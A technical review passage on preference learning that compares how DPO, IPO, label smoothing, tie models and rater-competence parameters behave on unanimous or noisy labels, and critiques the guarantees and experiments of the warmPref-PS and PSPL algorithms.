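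*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why the limit may be a good one, since standard results in learning theory imply that predictors with a large margin generalize well. These results concern the order of new pairs, not the size of their gaps. Soudry and colleagues point out that the loss on held-out data can rise even while training remains useful. A held-out pair in the wrong order adds more to the loss as the scores grow, even though the number of such pairs may be falling.

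Reward models only partly meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem applies most directly to a final linear layer on frozen features, but developers usually train the whole network. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which is commonly used to train neural networks, tend toward other solutions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that separable data have no finite best fit, so only the limiting direction is meaningful.

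### Policies trained on certain preferences

An infinite reward gap has a drastic effect on a policy. Let π(y) be the policy's probability of output y and π_ref(y) that of the starting model. With a KL coefficient τ, the best policy has π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ). For a chosen output w and a rejected output l, let

h = log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)),

which measures how far training has moved the log-odds between them. The best policy has h = Δ/τ.

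Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and puts τh in place of Δ in the Bradley-Terry loss. If a share P of the labels favors output w, the average loss is

−P·log σ(τh) − (1 − P)·log σ(−τh).

Its derivative is zero when σ(τh) = P, so

h = log(P/(1 − P))/τ.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula. At P = 0.8, a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, as intended. But at P = 1, the logarithm is infinite and remains infinite when divided by τ. The policy that minimises the loss therefore never produces the rejected output, however large τ is, even if the starting model produced that output half the time.

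RLHF with a separate reward model would have the same problem if the reward gap became infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that this doesn't happen in practice, because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit the labels. If the learned gap stops at 3, the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. The odds between the outputs change by a factor of 20 at τ = 1 but only 1.35 at τ = 10. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

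To test the prediction, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies over three outputs, with one label for each pair and labels that formed a consistent ranking. After up to 18,000 steps, the DPO policy put all its probability on the top output for every τ they tried. They also report that, under DPO, the probability of an output that never won fell to zero. The dataset printed for that test has no comparison involving that output, so the DPO loss would not depend on its score. The actual dataset therefore probably included at least one comparison that the output lost.

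### A finite target: IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. They describe a family of objectives that maximise the average of an increasing function Ψ of the preference probability, minus the usual KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability itself, which never exceeds 1.

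They turn this into a loss that needs only individual labels. It treats each label as two data points:

1. With the chosen output first, the outcome is 1 and the loss is (h − 1/τ)².
2. With the rejected output first, the outcome is 0 and h changes sign, so the loss is (−h − 0)² = h².
3. The average of the two is (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant. The minimum is at h = 1/(2τ).

Each label therefore sets a fixed target for the change in the log-odds. The target is 5 at τ = 0.1 and 0.05 at τ = 10. If labels for the pair disagree, the squared loss averages their targets, which gives h = (P − 1/2)/τ. The table shows the probability of the rejected output when there are two outputs and the starting model gives them equal probability.

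| Share of labels for the chosen output | DPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.200 | 0.465 | 0.426 | 0.493 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.387 | 0.380 | 0.488 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.285 | 0.378 | 0.488 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.488 |

The difference between a preference of 99% and one of 100% is tiny in IPO but infinite in DPO. But IPO's target for a unanimous pair is the same whether one output is slightly better or far better. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* shows that when a policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, IPO reduces to ordinary linear regression with the same target for every label.

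IPO also does not control the probability of outputs missing from the data. Its loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of two compared outputs, but that ratio can hold even if most of the probability moves to a third output. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the KL divergence from the starting model can then be unbounded. DPO has the same problem because its loss depends on the same ratios.

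In another test, with four outputs, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO picked an output that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. IPO picked the output that beat every rival 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the extreme 99% win rate. However, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, DPO ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The reported result is hard to reconcile with this theorem. If all pairs are equally common, the output that beat every rival has the highest Borda count, so DPO should have picked it too. IPO uses the Borda count as its objective.

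Shirali and colleagues also show that a finite fit can mislead when raters have different tastes. In their example, half the users value three outputs at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4. The second output has the highest average value. DPO ranks it above the first output when users have β = 0.5 but below it when they have β = 1. If all users were deterministic, the votes on every pair would split evenly, so the labels would satisfy Ford's condition and DPO would treat the three outputs as equally good.

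### Remedies and their assumptions about the rater

A penalty on large scores works like the prior in the two-output example. It assumes a typical size for reward gaps, which the developer must supply. If the developer averages the loss over labels before adding the penalty, the penalty's weight sets the gap on a single pair, and extra unanimous labels no longer widen it. A hard limit on the scores also guarantees a finite fit, but Bong and Rinaldo consider it unrealistic in many settings to know the right limit in advance.

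Early stopping makes no explicit assumption about the rater. The reward gap Δ depends on the number of training steps instead of the number of labels. If each step adds σ(−Δ) to the gap, the gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. Choosing when to stop therefore sets the scale of the reward, even if the developer bases that choice on the loss on held-out labels.

Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of treating the chosen output as better with probability 1, the loss uses 1 − ε:

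−(1 − ε)·log σ(Δ) − ε·log σ(−Δ).

The minimum is at σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, which gives a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 4.60 at ε = 0.01. Smoothing in effect assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, so at ε = 0.1 a sufficiently flexible model will assign a gap of 2.20 to every pair it has seen. In DPO, smoothing means that τ again affects the optimum, because the target becomes h = 2.20/τ. For unanimous labels, IPO has the same target as DPO with ε = 0.38, which is much stronger smoothing than ε = 0.1.

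Smoothing differs from fitting the flip model. In the flip model, the probability of the label, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), still rises with the score gap Δ, so unanimous labels still give an infinite gap. The flip model does limit the damage from a wrong label.

A noise-corrected loss tries to recover the loss that the labels would have had without flips. Let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ). The corrected loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ))/(1 − 2ε).

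If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the terms in ℓ(−Δ) cancel on average and the expected corrected loss is exactly ℓ(Δ). The correction assumes that the developer knows ε and that flips are independent of the pair. If no labels are flipped, the correction makes the problem worse, because −εℓ(−Δ) falls without limit as Δ grows.

The next table compares the gaps that the methods fit to one pair that has 100 labels. The methods that need a lapse rate use ε = 0.1. The IPO row shows τh, which takes the place of the reward gap.

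| Method | All 100 agree | 90 agree | 80 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | infinite | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Usual loss with a standard normal prior | 3.36 | 1.99 | 1.31 |
| Label smoothing | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Flip model | infinite | infinite | 1.95 |
| Noise-corrected loss | infinite | infinite | 1.95 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Suppose an expert rater clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The flip model and the corrected loss account for these errors, so they give the infinite gap that an error-free expert would produce. Smoothing adds artificial errors to the real ones and shrinks the gap to 1.52. None of the methods recovers the true gap, because the expert's error rate doesn't depend on it.

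### Graded labels and ties

Raters can also supply some of the missing information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn a graded answer into a number Z between 0 and 1 and use it as the target:

−Z·log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z)·log σ(−Δ).

With five grades, "slightly better" becomes 0.75 (a gap of 1.10) and "the same" becomes 0.5 (a gap of 0). "Better" becomes 1, so a pair with only this grade still has an infinite fitted gap. Liu and colleagues mention that the Llama 3 developers collected four grades of preference but merged the top two and discarded the rest.

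Their method assumes that the average grade equals the share of people who prefer the output. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer it. This makes sense for a population that disagrees, but not for experts who all notice the same small difference. If every expert slightly prefers B to A, the share is 100% and the correct grade under this rule is 1. An expert who answers "slightly better" is describing how much better B is, so recording that answer as 0.75 is only a convention.

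Liu and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, a reward model trained on finer grades is no more prone to fitting noise than one trained on binary labels. In their experiments, finer grades gave more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some ties helped.

Ties can make the fit finite because they keep the fitted rewards of tied outputs from moving infinitely far apart. Butler and Whelan describe a simple approach that counts a tie as half a win for each output, which creates an arrow in both directions. The Rao-Kupper model instead assumes a threshold of perception α. The rater prefers output i with probability σ(Δ − α), prefers j with probability σ(−Δ − α), and otherwise calls a tie. If we multiply both arguments by β and let β go to infinity, the rater calls a tie exactly when |Δ| < α, so even deterministic labels contain some information about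 the size of the gap.

Suppose such a rater ties A with B, ties B with C, and prefers C to A. If α = 1.10, equally good outputs tie half the time, and the fitted gaps are 0.90 between A and B, 0.90 between B and C, and 1.80 between A and C. If the rater never calls a tie, the fitted gaps are infinite again.

Chen and colleagues tested ties with DPO on translation and summarisation. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the policy closer to the starting model but reduced the quality of its outputs at nearly every distance from that model. Quality did not fall in this way when they labelled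 the tied pairs as ties and used the Rao-Kupper model or Davidson's similar model. To label ties, the rater must be able to recognise a close pair, and a forced choice would hide that the pair was close.

### Bounded scores and recent comparisons

Another remedy is to put the scores on a fixed scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a language model to assign each output a probability for every rating on the scale. The loss uses the probability that the chosen output's rating is higher than the rejected one's. Unanimous labels push the chosen output toward the top of the scale and the rejected one toward the bottom. The gap between their scores stays finite, but it again depends more on the scale than on the outputs.

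The paper claims accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. The table gives part of its comparison. The overall score is the average of four benchmarks, including PPE-P and RMB.

| Reward model | Overall | PPE-P | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 27 billion parameters | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Ordinal, 32 billion parameters | 74.2 | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| Ordinal with quality labels, 32 billion parameters | 73.9 | 64.6 | 74.8 |

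The ordinal model does better overall, but the Bradley-Terry model scores higher on PPE-P. The two start from different language models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The quality labels, which mark outputs as good, normal or bad, should tie the model's scores to an absolute standard. Using them changed the overall benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes, although benchmarks that test only which output scores higher would not detect a better scale.

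Sun and colleagues' 2025 simulations used the same data for each loss. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss evidently still found good outputs when the labels were nearly deterministic, but the test depended only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them.

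## What a learner gains from knowing the rater's competence

If a learner's only information is one rater's labels, knowing β hardly helps. A wrong value scales all the reward gaps by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. β matters once the learner also has other information about the rewards, such as a prior or numerical scores, because the learner must then decide how much weight to give the labels.

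Suppose the true gap between two outputs is 1, and a rater with β = 1 picks the better output in 73 of 100 labels. The learner also has ten numerical measurements of the gap, which average 1 and have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the learner assumes that the rater's deliberateness is b, its best estimate of the gap minimises

−73·log σ(bΔ) − 27·log σ(−bΔ) + 5(Δ − 1)².

| Assumed β | Gap from the labels alone | Gap from labels and measurements |
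|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A learner that assumes β = 10 treats the labels as a very precise measurement of a tiny gap, so the labels override the ten correct measurements. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 gives the labels little weight and stays close to the truth. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* similarly finds that overestimating people's rationality can have "dire effects" on the learned reward. But underestimating β can be the worse mistake. With one measurement instead of ten, the learner that assumes β = 0.1 estimates a gap of 2.64, which is further from the truth than 0.10.

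The same paper argues that developers should estimate β from human data for each type of feedback rather than use one default value. Doing so improved the learned rewards even when people had systematic biases outside the model. The paper also reports that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if β is the same for both. One possible reason is that when β is small, the information in a choice is about β² times the variance of a feature among the options. If a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that variance is 1/12 for a demonstration chosen from all the options, but 1/4 for a comparison between the two extremes.

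### warmPref-PS: labels first, then scores

Agnihotri and colleagues designed the warmPref-PS algorithm for a developer who already has a set of comparisons and then collects numerical scores. The comparisons might come from the general population and the scores from one user, or from a reward model that stands in for people. The learner chooses among a fixed list of outputs and tries to keep its cumulative regret low. Cumulative regret is the reward it loses over all rounds by not showing the best output.

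1. The learner starts with a normal prior over the true weights θ.
2. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the existing labels, which depends on β and λ.
3. In each round, it draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and shows the output that those weights rank highest.
4. It receives a noisy score for that output, updates its beliefs and returns to step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 are called posterior sampling. The random draw makes the learner try outputs it is unsure about, because some draws rank them first. If the learner overestimates β, it becomes too confident after step 2 and may never try an output that the rater undervalued.

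Exact updating is too difficult to compute, so the practical version minimises a loss. Let R_s be the score in round s, φ_s the features of the output shown, and x_n the features of the chosen output minus those of the rejected one in label n. Apart from the prior on θ, the loss is

½Σ(R_s − ⟨φ_s, θ⟩)² − Σ log σ(β⟨x_n, ϑ⟩) + (λ²/2)‖θ − ϑ‖².

The scores affect the true weights θ, and the labels affect the rater's weights ϑ. The last term keeps θ and ϑ close to each other, and closer when λ is large. Minimising the loss gives a single best estimate, but posterior sampling needs random draws. So in each round, the algorithm adds noise to the past scores and the prior, drops each label with probability one half, and minimises the loss again.

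Keeping ϑ as a separate unknown also avoids a problem in the formula for step 2, which multiplies the label probabilities as if the labels were independent given θ. They are independent only when λ is infinite, because at finite λ all of a rater's labels share the same errors in ϑ.

The loss also shows how informative a rater's labels can be. With unlimited labels and a known, finite β, the learner would know ϑ exactly, but each weight in ϑ would still differ from the true weight by an error with standard deviation 1/λ. The labels would therefore be as informative as λ² direct scores of each feature, if each score has noise with standard deviation 1. That is one score per feature for a rater with λ = 1 and 100 for a rater with λ = 10. A learner that knows λ can tell when to rely on the scores instead of the labels.

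### How many labels find the best output?

Agnihotri and colleagues first consider two outputs and a rater with infinite λ. Let p be the learner's prior probability that the first output is better, and let f be the chance of error the learner will accept.

1. If all N labels favor the first output, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds p/(1 − p) by exp(NβΔ).
2. The resulting odds have to exceed (1 − f)/f.
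3. Solving for N gives N > log((1/f − 1)(1/p − 1))/(βΔ).

With p = 0.5, f = 0.01 and a gap of 1, the right side is 4.6/β. This falls to zero as β goes to infinity, so one label is enough. At finite β, the formula underestimates how many labels are needed because it assumes that they all agree. For a rater with β = 1, it gives five labels, but reaching a lead of five takes about 11 on average.

With more outputs, even a perfect rater must see enough of the pairs. The paper assumes that someone draws the outputs for each comparison at random. For K outputs, it finds that the learner can identify the best one with probability at least 1 − f if the number of labels exceeds

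(log K + (k_max − 1)·log log K) / (μ_min²·f).

Here μ_min is the smallest probability of drawing any particular output, and k_max is the number of labels needed for the hardest pair. With K = 10 and μ_min = f = 0.1, the formula gives about 5,639 labels if the hardest pair needs five and 2,303 if it needs one. Moving to a perfect rater therefore saves less than 60% of the labels. (If β goes to infinity in the formula, k_max falls to 0 and the total to 1,469, but the proof needs at least one label for each pair.)

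The formula is very conservative because it uses a simple inequality in which the number of labels grows with 1/f instead of the logarithm of 1/f. The next table shows how many labels a perfect rater has to give under different requirements. For random draws, it uses a 10% chance of failure and an equal chance of drawing each of the ten outputs.

| Requirement | Labels |
|---|---|
| The learner chooses the pairs and finds the best output | 9 |
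| Random pairs, until every other output has lost once | about 120 |
| Random pairs, until every pair has appeared | about 300 |
| The paper's formula | 2,303 |

Random pairs are inefficient mainly because of the second-best output. It loses only to the best output, and a random draw produces that pair 2% of the time. Choosing the pairs well can therefore save more labels than improving the rater.

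### A guarantee that fails for a perfect rater

The paper also bounds the cumulative regret, and the bound falls as the set of outputs that could still be the best shrinks. This set contains each output that has won at least one comparison and each output that has not yet appeared. According to the paper, the expected size of this set is at most 2/T in the expert limit, where T is the number of rounds with scores.

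This cannot be correct, since an output needs only one win to enter the set. Once a perfect rater has labelled all pairs of ten outputs, nine of the outputs have won at least once. The proof seems to treat every win as a win over the best output.

In the expert limit, we can solve the problem with a different set, the outputs that have never lost. A perfect rater never rejects the best output, so that output always stays in the set. After 20 random labels, the set contains 2.9 of the ten outputs on average. The general regret theorem that Agnihotri and colleagues take from Hao and colleagues applies to this set. For 100 rounds, the main term of the bound is 48 without labels and about 17.5 with 20 perfect labels. With the paper's own set of nine outputs, it would still be 44.

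The order of the limits matters here too. If β goes to infinity while λ stays finite, the paper's bound on the chance of having excluded the best output rises to 1. The guarantee disappears because a fully deliberate rater with mistaken weights may reject the best output every time.

### PSPL: comparisons throughout

The 2026 paper by Agnihotri and colleagues replaces the scores with further comparisons. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), is for tasks with several steps, such as a long conversation. The learner does not know the reward or how its actions change the situation. Poor performance during training does not count against it, since only the quality of its final policy matters.

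1. The learner uses the existing comparisons to form beliefs about the reward and about the effects of actions.
2. It draws two possible versions of the task at random from these beliefs and works out the best policy for each.
3. It runs each policy once and asks the rater which of the two sequences was better.
4. It updates its beliefs and repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of episodes.
5. It returns the policy that is best under its most probable estimate of the task.

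PSPL's loss is similar to that of warmPref-PS, and λ again ties θ to ϑ. But the new comparisons also depend on ϑ, so nothing the learner collects during training measures θ directly. Numerical scores can eventually correct a rater's mistaken weights in warmPref-PS, whereas more labels from the same rater in PSPL only improve the estimate of that rater's opinion.

For the earlier pair of outputs, whose true gap is 1, a rater with infinite β and λ = 1 has a 15.9% chance of always preferring the worse output. If it does, PSPL will recommend that output however many labels it receives. Yet the paper's bound on the final policy's regret falls to zero as the number of episodes grows, for any λ. The proof seems to drop the error in the reward when it compares the learned task with the true one, keeping only the error in predicting what happens next. The bound therefore covers the learner's progress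 in predicting the effects of its actions, but not in learning the reward.

### The sign of λ in PSPL's error bound

PSPL's guarantee also relies on the bound on the rater's errors mentioned earlier, in which a sign error seems to make less knowledgeable raters more reliable. We can derive the correct sign. Let Δ_min be the smallest true gap in the dataset, d the number of features, and m the largest error in any of the rater's weights. As in the paper, we assume that the absolute differences between two sequences' features add up to at most B.

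1. The errors in the weights can change the perceived gap by at most Bm, so the rater perceives a gap of at least Δ_min − Bm in favor of the better sequence.
2. The probability of a wrong label is then at most σ(−β(Δ_min − Bm)), which is below exp(βBm − βΔ_min).
3. The paper argues that m is at most √(2·log(2√d·N))/λ, except with probability 1/N.
4. The bound is therefore exp(+βB√(2·log(2√d·N))/λ − βΔ_min) + 1/N.

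The printed version has a minus sign before the first term in the exponent. The table compares the two for β = 10, B = 1, d = 4, N = 20 and Δ_min = 0.5.

| λ | Printed bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.050 | above 1, so no guarantee |

The derivation counts a label as wrong when it contradicts the true reward. Under the corrected bound, raising β helps only if λ is large enough (above 5.9 in this example). Below that value, the errors in the rater's weights can exceed the smallest gap, and a more deliberate rater makes them more consistently. The 2024 regret bound for warmPref-PS has the correct sign.

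In the expert limit, the first term disappears and the bound γ falls to 1/N. The 1/N remains only because the proof allows for unusually large errors in the weights, even though there are none with a perfect rater.

The paper then uses γ to bound the probability δ_2 that the existing comparisons fail to reveal the best policy:

δ_2 = 2·exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4).

With 20 labels from a perfect rater, γ is 0.05 and δ_2 is about 0.014. Setting γ to zero lowers δ_2 to 0.0067, so about half of δ_2 comes from the 1/N in γ. The first term of δ_2 has another error, because it gets smaller as the rater makes more mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses at this step, gives exp(−N(1 − 3γ)²/4) instead of exp(−N(1 + γ)²). With this correction and the same factor of 2, δ_2 rises to about 0.068.

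The formula also doesn't account for how many comparisons it takes to cover the task. In a task with six situations, two actions and 20 steps, no policy can lose more than 20. After 1,000 episodes and with 20 perfect labels, the paper bounds the regret at 10.5 with 85% confidence. With 100 perfect labels, the bound is 0.0005. Such a steep fall isn't plausible. The proof treats every relevant situation as if it appeared in all N comparisons. It also treats the sequences that a good rater prefers as examples of the best policy, although even a perfect rater who sees two poor sequences has to prefer one of them.

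These errors affect the guarantees but not the algorithms, whose losses use β and λ correctly. The evidence that the algorithms work comes from experiments.

### Experiments with simulated raters

Agnihotri and colleagues tested warmPref-PS on artificial data. By default, each test used ten outputs with four features each, 20 labels from a rater with β = 10 and λ = 100, and 100 rounds of scores. They averaged results over five runs. The next table shows cumulative regret in tests that varied the number of features and the correlation between outputs. Plain posterior sampling and LinTS, a similar method for linear rewards, use the scores but not the labels.

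| Features | Correlation | Posterior sampling | LinTS | warmPref-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 34.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 34.8 |

The labels reduce regret by about 45% compared with plain posterior sampling. The researchers also report that as few as five labels from a "mediocre" rater with β = 5 reduced regret by 25 to 50%. Twenty random draws cover only about 15 of the 45 pairs on average, and five cover about four. Labels evidently help long before they identify the best output, partly because outputs share features.

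However, the table doesn't show what the learner gains from knowing β and λ, because the other two methods have no labels. A fairer test would give two learners the same labels and tell only one of them how competent the rater is. One of the paper's experiments comes close. The researchers set λ to 10,000 and compared a learner that knew β with learners that estimated it from the labels, either by maximum likelihood or from the entropy of the data. Estimating β increased the regret, but those learners still did better than posterior sampling without labels.

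The researchers also deliberately gave the learner wrong values of β in one test, where the true value was 10, and of λ in another, where it was 1,000. Regret rose as the assumed value moved away from the true one, but warmPref-PS still had lower regret than the methods it was compared with.

The test of λ is less demanding than it looks. A rater with λ = 1,000 misses each weight by about 0.001. Twenty labels carry at most 20 bits of information, or five bits for each of four features, which would narrow a weight to about 1/32 of its initial range. That is too coarse to detect errors of 0.001 or even 0.01, so assuming λ = 100 instead of 1,000 should make almost no difference. A harder test would use a rater with λ = 1 and a learner that assumes λ = 1,000.

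warmPref-PS also beat the other methods when it expected a noisy rater but the labels came from a deterministic one. But if the perceived gaps have a standard deviation of 1, a rater with β = 10 gives the same label as a deterministic rater about 94.5% of the time. Replacing one with the other changes about one label in 20. The result shows that the algorithm tolerates a nearly correct model of the rater, and says little about a learner that assumes β = 1 when the labels are deterministic.

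### PSPL in games and image generation

Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL in two standard environments. In RiverSwim, the learner must swim against a current to reach the larger reward, and in MountainCar, it must drive a weak car up a hill. PSPL started with 1,000 comparisons from a rater with β = 10 and λ = 50, and ended with lower regret than two other methods that learn from comparisons, Logistic Preference based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL) and Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS).

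LPbRL did not use the 1,000 comparisons because its designers had not specified how to include them. DPS used them, so it is the better baseline. But DPS differs from PSPL in more than its treatment of competence, and the result does not separate the effects of these differences. Two other baselines, DPO and IPO, train only on the initial dataset, while PSPL received new comparisons during training, so some of its advantage over them presumably came from the extra data.

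As with warmPref-PS, PSPL's regret fell when β, λ or the number of initial labels increased. The tests were repeated with wrong values of β and λ and with a deterministic rater. Larger errors in the assumed values made PSPL perform worse, but it still outperformed LPbRL and DPS.

The third test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset with more than 500,000 human comparisons of images generated from 35,000 prompts. The learner treated the 50 steps that produce an image as one sequence. It formed its initial beliefs from 50,000 human comparisons and then collected new labels. PSPL produced images with higher average scores than DPS but took 3.73 hours to train, compared with 3.52 for DPS.

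A simulated rater gave the new labels in this test, always preferring the image with the higher reward. The reward formula combined two existing models, with a weight of 0.7 on ImageReward and 0.3 on an aesthetic score. The researchers chose this perfect rater for ease of comparison, citing their finding that PSPL tolerates errors in β and λ. They then used the same formula to judge the final images.

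### When a comparison is worth its price

A learner that knows β can also decide whether a label is worth buying. Agnihotri and colleagues describe an extension of warmPref-PS in which the learner can pay for a comparison between its two top-ranked outputs. It pays when the outputs' estimated rewards differ by less than a threshold that depends on the price, β and λ. They present preliminary experiments but leave the formula for the threshold to later work.

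The value of a label for a single decision is the average increase in reward from being able to change the choice after seeing the label. We can calculate it, for example, when the learner's belief about the gap between the two outputs is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the rater has infinite λ.

| Expected gap | Label from a perfect rater | Label from a rater with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
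| 0 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

At an expected gap of 0, a learner that loses 0.3 by asking should ask the perfect rater but not the one with β = 1. At an expected gap of 1, a label from the weaker rater has no value for this decision, because the learner should keep its original choice even if the rater prefers the other output. The expected gap would still be about 0.4 in favor of the original choice.

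A learner that mistook this rater for a perfect one would change its choice whenever the rater disagreed, and would lose 0.125 of reward on average, plus the price of the label. Knowing β helps because the same label is useful, useless or harmful depending on what the learner believes about the rater. The learner may still want to buy labels that cannot change the current decision if they will help with later ones. The learner in Barnett and colleagues' simulation needed the β values for a similar reason when choosing among 21 teachers.

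### What error-free labels leave untested

Simulated raters are easy to produce, and a researcher can set their β and λ exactly. But the learner in these simulations usually starts with the right family of models and is uncertain only about the parameter values. In most of the tests of warmPref-PS and PSPL, the rater chooses according to σ(βΔ) with a personal ϑ, as the learner assumes. The deterministic raters differ only in having no noise. A person who loses concentration, or who knows more about medicine than about programming, departs from the model in ways that no choice of β and λ can account for.

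Error-free labels are an even weaker test of competence modelling. If every new label is correct, a method that treats every label as correct is already right, so estimating competence gives no advantage. The Pick-a-Pic experiment can show that PSPL uses perfect comparisons efficiently, but not that it would discount a careless person's labels by the right amount.

The rater in that experiment was also perfect only by the formula's standard. If the formula scores glossy images too highly, the rater prefers them, PSPL learns to produce them, and they score well in the final evaluation. People might prefer the images from DPS. The 50,000 initial comparisons did come from people, but their λ here measures how well their taste matches the formula, and nobody knows that match in advance.

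A learner can mistake a correct label for an error when its reward model leaves out something the rater judges by. PSPL's reward model for images used only three features: how well the image matches the prompt, the size of the noise at each step, and the position of the step in the sequence. The position feature has the same total for every image, so its weight can't be learned from comparisons. If the formula prefers one of two images for its aesthetic quality, the remaining two features may favor the other one. The learner would then have to treat the correct label as noise, and its best value of β would be finite even though the rater never errs.

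To measure the gain with human raters, a developer could train two learners on the same human labels, one using estimated values of β and λ and the other treating all raters alike. People who supplied none of the labels could then compare the two learners' outputs.
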